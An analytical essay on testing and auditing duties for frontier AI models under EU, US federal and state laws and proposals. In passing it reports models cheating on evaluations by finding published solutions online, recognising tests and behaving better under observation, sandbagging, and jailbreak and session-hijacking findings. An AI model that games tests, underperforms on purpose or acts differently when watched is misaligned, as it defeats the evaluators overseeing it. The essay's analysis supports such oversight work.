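Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art. Developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail. The Code of Practice sets out more detailed requirements for companies that sign it. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must complete a full assessment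 before release and run lighter tests at set points during development. They must also test their safeguards, try as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and guard against models that underperform on purpose. In most cases, they must also use outside evaluators.

Anthropic proposes that federal law require developers to test their models for risks from biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. Each developer would run the tests itself and, starting within six months of the law's enactment, regularly engage an outside evaluator with access to its most capable models. It would publish the methods and results when it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. For a model that stays inside the company, the proposal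 relies on the risk report due every six months. A developer could therefore use a dangerous model internally for nearly six months before outsiders read anything about it.

OpenAI's federal blueprint covers similar risks, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The main test would be an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Once CAISI had the capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo this evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine capabilities, safeguards and the resulting risk, and could recommend changes but not block the release. Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically review internal use.

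If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when the testers were most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. That seems clearly better, provided the extension does end. Otherwise an underfunded agency could hold up a safe model indefinitely.

Funding makes this a practical concern. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June, a House committee unanimously advanced a bill by Representative Obernolte to establish the center in law with $20 million a year. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

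The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and already has classified computing. Developers would have to take part in its testing program and hand over materials on request, including model weights and training data. Anyone who deployed a covered model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not set a score that a model must reach to be deployed.

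The only federal program for testing models before release is voluntary. An executive order from June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). It gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White House finalized the testing framework in August, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. The framework covers models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House had not disclosed the metrics or the start date when it finalized the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and the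 document was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. The government seems to have less reason to withhold the list of risks, the minimum standards for a test or the start date. Thirty days is enough for automated tests and a serious attempt to break the safeguards, but not for an eight-week laboratory trial.

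| Law or proposal | Risks to test | When | Main tester | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Weapons, cyber offense, loss of control, manipulation | During development and before release | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Act is law; Code is voluntary |
| Anthropic | Biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, automated AI research | At significant releases, with risk reports every six months | Developer, then an outside evaluator | Company proposal |
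| OpenAI | Cyber, weapons, loss of control, misalignment, AI that speeds up its own development | Before public release, plus periodic reviews | CAISI and certified assessors | Company proposal |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Loss of control, weaponization and other serious harms | Participation is a condition of deployment | Department of Energy | Bill, not law |
| June 2026 executive order | Hacking abilities | Up to 30 days before release | Federal government | In effect; voluntary for companies |

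### What recent tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. This shows that safeguards can improve a great deal and that testers can measure the improvement, but a skilled attacker could still get past the stronger safeguards in about one working day.

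In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't establish that the model could break into a well-guarded company. Three successes are still enough to show that it can carry out a long attack by itself, though ten failures would have been much weaker evidence that it couldn't.

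CAISI compared Chinese and American models in September 2025. When its testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. This is good evidence of a difference between the developers, but a determined attacker with a better technique might succeed far more than 8% of the time. Another case from the same year supports having government testers. CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that the company's engineers had thought harmless. By combining them with an attack on the model itself, CAISI could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

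CAISI has also caught models cheating on its tests, for example by finding published solutions online during a cybersecurity exercise. An evaluator who doesn't read the test records can easily mistake this for skill.

Testers are running out of tasks long enough to measure what AI models can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates these models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a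 year, so METR would need tasks that take an expert about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to find the limit of next year's models.

An earlier version of METR's test had already reached this limit. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The dataset had only 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The new set has longer tasks, but, as Faisal points out, the times humans need to complete them are mostly estimates.

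Officials can reasonably use time horizons to judge how fast capabilities are growing, but the measurements are too imprecise for a statute to impose duties at exactly 40 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. It also found that a plausible systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take people could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn 40 hours into anything from about 17 to 92. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

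Tasks without a checkable answer are even harder to measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal notes that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, a year after every model had been clearly below it. There are only a few tasks of this kind, though they are probably closer than coding problems to the judgment that automated AI research would need.

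METR has tried to measure that risk more directly by investigating how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's study, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The interval in METR's published estimate is too wide to settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

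Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Anthropic may well be right, but a regulator would still need to see that evidence.

### How many clean trials are enough

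If a model's safeguards block all n harmful requests in a test, and the trials are independent, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate p is about 3/n. The chance of blocking every request is (1 − p)^n, and the upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is about 3.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is one failure. For 1 in a million, they need 3 million without a failure. Testers can manage this many trials when the questions are short and a computer can grade the answers. But if each trial were a long task that cost $100 to run, testing one model for one risk with 30,000 trials would cost $3 million, nearly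 a third of CAISI's 2026 appropriation.

The trials are rarely independent, either. Testers often write a few hundred harmful requests and have a computer rephrase each one many times. Producing 100 versions of each of 300 requests gives 30,000 trials. If the versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, those trials provide little more information than 300 independent ones, and the upper bound is closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000.

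Attackers can succeed more often than a measured failure rate suggests because they adapt. If a safeguard fails on 1 in 10,000 requests, someone who sends 10,000 random requests has a 63% chance of at least one success. A real attacker learns from each refusal and may need only a few dozen tries. The 3/n bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and attackers look for requests of a different kind.

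The time skilled testers need to break a safeguard is often a more useful measure than the percentage of requests it blocks. That time depends on who is testing, so a law would need to specify the testers' skill and access, and it should require more than one team. Regulators should also ask how quickly the developer detects and fixes a new jailbreak.

Percentages are also hard to compare between companies. If a filter fails on 1% of tries, a company that gives its testers one try per request will report a 1% failure rate. Another company with the same filter that allows 100 tries per request and counts any success will report 63%, assuming the tries are independent. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work showing that differences in reported attack success often come from such measurement choices rather than the quality of the attacks.

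### Models that recognize a test

A model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. The scenario may be too neat, the company in it may not exist, or the files may have no history. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the test measures how it behaves under observation. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behavior accordingly, and that reliable testing before release has become harder.

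Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in the ones it recognizes. If it shows no bad behavior in 30,000 trials, only the 3,000 it mistook for real use are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its rate of bad behavior rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognizes 99% of tests, only 300 trials count, and the bound is 1 in 100. In practice, testers don't know what percentage of tests the model recognizes, so they can't confidently correct the bound.

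Whether a model can recognize a test matters most for loss of control, where the danger comes from what the model chooses to do. It matters much less for a separate filter that screens requests, because the filter handles test and real requests the same way. Capability tests fall in between. A model that recognized a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2025 exercise, one team at the UK institute trained models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify those models. The second team could not do so reliably, although training a model on correct examples often restored the hidden abilities.

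Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for instance by basing them on records of real use, and they can also examine the model's internal workings. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to represent being in a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. Outsiders need deep access to a model to do this, so a law that gives evaluators only an ordinary user account would rule out some of the best available checks.

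### Whether the science is ready for a legal duty

There is a reasonable case for legislators to wait. Anthropic itself calls frontier AI evaluation a "young" discipline. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring two of OpenAI's main concerns, loss of control and AI that accelerates its own development. Khan adds that a duty to monitor something nobody can define doesn't bind anyone. A law requiring models to score below 20% on a particular test would be worse than useless if developers learned to train for that test.

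This is a strong objection to pass marks, but a law can require good tests without prescribing a score. It could require a developer to write down before testing how harm could occur, test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and give testers a minimum amount of time and access. The developer would also report how many trials it ran, how many were independent, and any evidence that the model recognized it was being tested. Officials can check all of this today, even for loss of control. The Code of Practice already takes roughly this approach, requiring rigor rather than fixed scores.

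Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the machine learning conference NeurIPS bar researchers from claiming that a model is below a danger threshold if they can't show their evidence even to confidential reviewers. A regulator could apply the same rule to developers. A company that ran 300 independent trials without a failure could claim a failure rate below 1 in 100, but nothing stronger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar demand of the executive order's program, arguing that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs wholly on "institutional faith".

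A developer could meet a duty based on test quality by running excellent tests, honestly reporting that they were inconclusive, and releasing the model anyway. So the law also has to specify what developers must do when a good test can't rule out a dangerous capability. The safest default is to require the same safeguards as if the model had that capability. Anthropic did this voluntarily in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological and similar weapons.

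That default would burden some harmless models, and as models improve, tests will more often fail to rule out danger. But it would give developers a reason to pay for better tests, since a convincing negative result would spare them the cost of the safeguards. A pure disclosure rule gives them the opposite incentive, because a developer that looks less carefully has less to disclose.

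## Independent audits and licensed verification

A rule about good testing works only if outsiders can check whether the developer followed it. A developer could leave bad trials out of its report, or give its testers two days and describe the effort as extensive, and readers could not tell. Several laws and bills therefore give outsiders access to the company's records, though they differ most in what those outsiders judge.

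In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the framework and the safeguards reduce risk enough. Suppose a company promised "appropriate content filtering" and then installed a filter that its own testers bypassed in an afternoon. The compliance auditor confirms that the filter was running at launch, that executives reviewed the test results, and that the transparency report described those results accurately, so the company passes. The adequacy assessor gets past the filter by rephrasing a few questions and reports that it gives almost no protection.

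Compliance audits are easier to do consistently. Two competent auditors with the same records should usually agree on whether a committee met or a test took place before release. They could easily disagree about whether a filter that holds out for seven hours is good enough, particularly if the law doesn't define the standard.

### The yearly audit for large developers

The July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would use both kinds of review. Starting a year after enactment, every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor annually. The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. The report would also cover the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority to carry it out.

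The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

A company that ran 19 of its 20 promised tests might have "substantially complied", even if it skipped the one for biological weapons. The duty to describe material deviations should reveal that omission if the auditor considers it material.

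### Licensed assessors for the largest developers

Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that would continually assess adequacy. The IVO would apply the bill's test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

To get a license as an independent verification organization (IVO), an applicant would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe and check corrections, how it would keep its methods current, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. The government would approve each IVO's tests instead of writing one test for everyone. IVOs could improve their methods without waiting for new regulations, but two licensed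 IVOs could hold similar developers to quite different standards.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license if the IVO's methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe. In the last case, the IVO could keep its license by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient correction that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a strong reason to record every weakness it finds, probably including some it considers minor. Developers would no doubt complain about trivial recommendations, but an overly thorough assessor seems much less dangerous than a lax one.

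An IVO would report at least every six months. Suppose it delivers a report on March 1. The Under Secretary and the developer receive it at the same time, so the company can't hold it back. The rest of the process takes a month:

- By March 15, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
- By March 22, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
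- By March 31, the developer sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that contains the framework, the key findings and the IVO's opinion. It must also have published a summary and a redacted copy of the original assessment by then.

If an IVO concludes that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, perhaps because the model has shown a new ability, it must report this within seven days. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has another seven to judge the response. Both documents must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days after the developer receives the new report. An IVO that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must also refer the matter for a possible emergency order.

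The bill's verification requirement would be slow to take effect. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first one with spare capacity was licensed, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If the rules took that long, the duty would begin about 18 months after enactment even if an IVO were licensed the same day the rules were finished, and the first report could arrive six months after that. If no organization qualified, the duty would never begin.

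### A duty to answer, with no clear duty to correct

The bill requires a developer to respond to recommended corrections but does not clearly require it to make them. A company could reply on March 15 that it intended to make two of five corrections. The IVO would write that this was inadequate, Commerce would receive the opinion, and the public would see some of the criticism. The company would still have met every deadline in the section on assessments, and that section would not require it to do more.

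The Under Secretary's regulations must include "provisions regarding circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This most naturally means that the regulations would specify when a developer has to make corrections. But the phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, and only IVOs hold licenses, so a developer's lawyers could argue that it refers to corrections IVOs must make to their own work. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring developers to make each correction, or an equally effective one, by a deadline unless the Under Secretary excused them.

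A rule that made an IVO's recommendations binding automatically would be easier to challenge under the Constitution than one that required the Under Secretary to confirm them. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. In 2025 the Court upheld a telephone subsidy program that a private company helps to run, partly because that company answers to the Federal Communications Commission.

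### Illinois requires audits and California regulates auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of developers' compliance and internal controls by a competent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which can't depend on the findings. The FRONTIER Act, which reached Congress about two weeks after the Illinois law was complete, would require a yearly audit with much the same design.

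Law firms describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Skadden and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describe it as a check of compliance with the whole act, but DLA Piper (2026) quotes statutory language that limits it to the section on frameworks. The narrower reading is probably right, because the statute's wording is better evidence than a summary. If so, an auditor would not necessarily check whether the company had reported all its critical safety incidents.

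On September 9, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office on the state senate's website, confirms the signing of SB 813 and calls the new system "voluntary".

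SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for designating auditors as IVOs. Under the final text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. A California IVO would therefore have official recognition of its expertise but no guaranteed clients, whereas a federal IVO's clients would be legally required to hire an auditor.

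Earlier versions of the California bill went much further. The 2025 version would have given developers immunity from civil suits if a designated private body certified their AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later version would have created a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and more demanding "advanced safety standards", according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators dropped the immunity, the commission and both sets of standards. Dropping the standards was the greater loss for safety, because designated auditors now have no official level of safety to assess against.

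AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with California law. The agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and unregistered auditors may not do this work from that date. According to the bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate systems they helped build, and nobody may negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An auditor also can't assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Each report must list any material gaps in access and anything in its scope that the auditor did not assess.

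Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. Without that rule, an auditor can write a favorable report and apply for a job at the company days later. This weakness matters because developers pay far more than most audit firms can.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both California bills because they would add a state-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The trade group's concern is reasonable because a developer could soon face Illinois audits, California registration and federal licensing, each with its own definition of a qualified auditor. However, SB 813 directs the agency to accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements where practicable, which should reduce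 duplication.

### Auditors who stay in the building

On December 7, 2026, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, or AB 1. The bill would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement" and a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The bill has more support than most do on their first day, with the speaker of the Assembly as a co-author and the state's attorney general as a co-sponsor. It could still change a great deal. A federal draft described in *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (Newsweek, 2026) would also block such state laws for three years if Congress adopted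 it.

An auditor who visits once a year sees the records the company has prepared, while one who works there all year can sit in on meetings where executives discuss failed tests, and can notice if the safety team has stopped attending. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s for similar reasons.

Evaluators may come to see the company's problems as its managers do. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined thousands of audits of factory working conditions and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. The study was observational, and some factories may simply have improved between visits, but the result is consistent enough with this concern to justify rotating evaluators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally moves its resident inspectors after at most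 seven years. For AI, two or three years would probably be better, since evaluators can learn a company's systems in months and the companies have many attractive jobs to offer them.

Anthropic has published outside reviews of some of its risk reports. In October 2025 it released a pilot report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, along with METR's review. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. A published disagreement is more informative than a certificate because readers can see which steps an expert found weak. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, the subject and the timing, and could end the reviews at any time. It also decided what to redact from METR's October 2026 assessment.

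| Law or practice | What outsiders judge | How often | Must developers take part? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance and internal controls | Yearly from 2028 | Yes | Law |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Compliance and internal controls | Yearly | Yes | Bill, not law |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Adequacy | At least every six months | Yes | Bill, not law |
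| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on what the auditor is hired for | No set schedule | No | Law; IVO criteria due by 2028 and registry by 2029 |
| ASSURE Act | Safety practices, seen from inside the company | Ongoing | Yes | Bill, introduced December 7, 2026 |
| Anthropic's reviews | Selected risk reports | When Anthropic arranges them | No | Voluntary |

### How much confidence an audit provides

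*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves, since two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information the company provides, and the conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor relies less on trusting the company and examines the whole organization. At level 4, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company.

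Suppose a developer ran 300 safeguard trials, deleted the 12 that failed and gave the auditor a log of the other 288. An auditor at level 1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, might well accept the log. An auditor at level 2 has more access to internal information and might interview the engineers who ran the trials, or notice that the computing records showed 300 runs. But the developer could falsify the computing records too. Ruling that out requires levels 3 and 4, which the paper says are not yet feasible.

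Brundage and colleagues recommend assurance level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Several contributors work for organizations that assess or test AI, such as Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have some interest in the field's growth. The scale is still useful because it would stop a company from advertising a shallow audit as proof of safety. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by requiring IVOs to describe every material limit on their access. Legislators could add a minimum level of assurance and raise it as methods improve.

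The paper also argues that findings should expire when the facts behind them change. A yearly audit suits slow-moving matters such as who reports to whom, but it works poorly for a model that the company updates every few weeks, since the auditor may arrive ten months after an important release. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic audits with reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring in between.

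### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

Under nearly all these arrangements, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An IVO with three equally large clients would lose a third of its revenue if one left, so each client would have leverage over it. Banning fees that depend on the result does little to reduce that leverage, because the auditor can still lose next year's contract.

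The best evidence on the problem comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years and randomly assigned 233 of them to a different system.

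At the 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams re-measured about a fifth of the readings without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

The old system was badly corrupted. Its auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulate air pollution, while the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful at the plants that had not hired them, so differences between auditors in skill or character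 can't explain the result.

The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which were most likely to face severe penalties from the regulator.

### How far the result applies to AI

The experiment shows that ordinary professionals will misreport legal violations on a large scale when the violator hires them, and that better incentives can largely prevent this. Nothing about that mechanism is specific to pollution. Enron is a similar example from American accounting, a much more prestigious profession. In 2000, the company paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services, a year before the accounts turned out to be fraudulent.

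But the auditors in Gujarat measured a physical quantity against a numerical limit. If one team found 100 milligrams of dust per cubic meter and another found 300, at least one of them had probably lied or made a mistake. Two honest IVOs could disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate because they imagine different attackers. Re-checks would work well for facts, such as whether a test took place or whether a known jailbreak still succeeds, and less well for the final judgment of whether the safeguard is adequate.

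IVOs would also produce far fewer reports than Gujarat's auditors produced readings. With a fifth of readings subject to re-checks, an auditor in Gujarat who falsified 20 of them had a 99% chance of having at least one re-checked. If the government re-examined a fifth of all IVO reports, an IVO that wrote two lenient reports a year would have only a 36% chance of having at least one re-examined. Officials should therefore re-check part of every IVO report instead of a sample of reports. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary do this by allowing extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, but it sets no minimum number of assessments.

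The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment would have worked without central payment or re-checks. A legislature that adopted only the cheapest element couldn't count on the full effect. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish the worst plants. If an agency can't require corrections, honest reports to it would give the public better information about a danger but might not reduce it.

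### Shopping for a lenient assessor

When developers choose their own assessors, they can pick the most lenient one. This is a bigger problem for assessing adequacy than compliance, because adequacy standards are vaguer and leave more room for leniency. If one licensed IVO expects a safeguard to withstand attacks by experts for 40 hours and another accepts four, a developer in a hurry will prefer the second, and the first will face pressure to relax its methods, even if nobody is corrupt.

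Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement that would prevent such shopping. They also propose disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors. Legislators could also borrow from American securities law, which requires a public company that changes its financial auditor to promptly disclose the change and any recent disagreements with the former auditor. Applying the same rule to IVOs would cost almost nothing and would make it harder for a developer to quietly dismiss an assessor after an unfavorable draft report.

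A pooled fund would go further. Each very large developer would pay a fee to the government or an independent board, which would assign IVOs and pay them. Random assignment is less useful when there are only three or four IVOs, and some may lack the expertise for a particular risk or have a conflict of interest with a particular company. The board could still choose at random among the eligible ones and appoint each for a fixed term so that the company couldn't remove it.

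The Senate voted in 2010 for a similar system for credit rating agencies, which had given top ratings to bad mortgage securities while taking payment from the issuers. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and issuers still choose their agencies. Agencies and issuers objected that assigned raters would have less reason to compete on quality. That objection has some force if buyers reward accurate ratings, but it is weak for catastrophic risk because most of the people who would benefit from a strict assessment don't choose the assessor.

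Charitable funding is another way to avoid dependence on fees. METR has declined payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. Developers can still put pressure on evaluators funded this way by denying further access to those who criticize them. A legal right of access, which the FRONTIER Act would give auditors and IVOs, may therefore protect independence as much as a change in who pays.

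### Access to secret material

Auditors need to see things that would be dangerous to publish, including unpatched jailbreaks, security plans and weapons-related tests. The FRONTIER Act would give both compliance auditors and IVOs unredacted records and access to staff and systems. A developer could require compliance auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. Restrictions on IVOs would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. That difference is sensible because IVOs have to run tests, which they can't do just by reading documents on site.

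Developers could redact trade secrets and security details from the published reports, but an official who thought they had removed too much from an IVO's report could ask the Under Secretary to rule within 30 days. The Under Secretary could also get the full version of an IVO's report on request. The bill is inconsistent about compliance audits. One provision gives the Under Secretary only a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. Congress should keep the second provision, or a company could hide its worst deviations from the regulator as well as the public.

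For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read it on site under strict confidentiality agreements, or having an AI system summarize it for the others. The second option is risky if the developer's own model writes the summary, because the auditor then relies on the product under investigation to select the important information about itself.

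Auditors also become targets for hostile governments, since an IVO that worked for three developers would hold a list of weaknesses in all their models. SB 813 addresses this risk by requiring the agency to consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend an IVO.

### Too few qualified auditors

Few people can test a frontier model well, and developers employ many of them at salaries that a small auditing firm can't match. For this reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation would start with government assessors, whereas the FRONTIER Act accepts the delay. The bill would let an IVO subcontract specialized work while remaining responsible for it. It would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

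Independence rules make the shortage of auditors worse, because the people who best understand how a laboratory might hide a bad result have often worked in one recently. AB 1405's 12-month rule seems about right, since it excludes only people who worked on the subject of the audit at the same company. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of independence from "the artificial intelligence industry" could exclude far more people, depending on the regulations. It is also unclear how an IVO that depends on developers' fees would meet that requirement.

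Illinois's audits begin in 2028, so the state can't wait for an audit market to mature. Accounting firms have the staff and procedures to check records at the scale Illinois needs, and AB 1405 already lets licensed accountants follow their own professional standards instead of several of its rules. These firms would be good at checking whether a committee met, but most would need outside specialists to judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was a serious attempt.

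If government did all the work itself, it would have to compete with the same salaries on less money, as CAISI's small budget suggests. A mixed system looks more realistic for the next few years. Private firms could handle compliance audits while government experts recheck part of every adequacy assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar system, with a nonprofit overseer modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies.

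### Certifying a weak standard

Critics of mandatory audits can fairly say that a compliance audit makes a bad framework look respectable. A company with such a framework could advertise that an independent expert had found it in full compliance, and few customers would ask what it had complied with. The audit also gives companies another reason to make vague promises, since an auditor can hardly find that a company has broken them.

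The objection applies to the Illinois law as it stands, but compliance audits are still worth keeping. Even a strict framework protects nobody if the company ignores it, and regulators who want to raise standards later will need auditors who know how these companies work. Audits also catch dishonesty, such as reports of tests that never took place.

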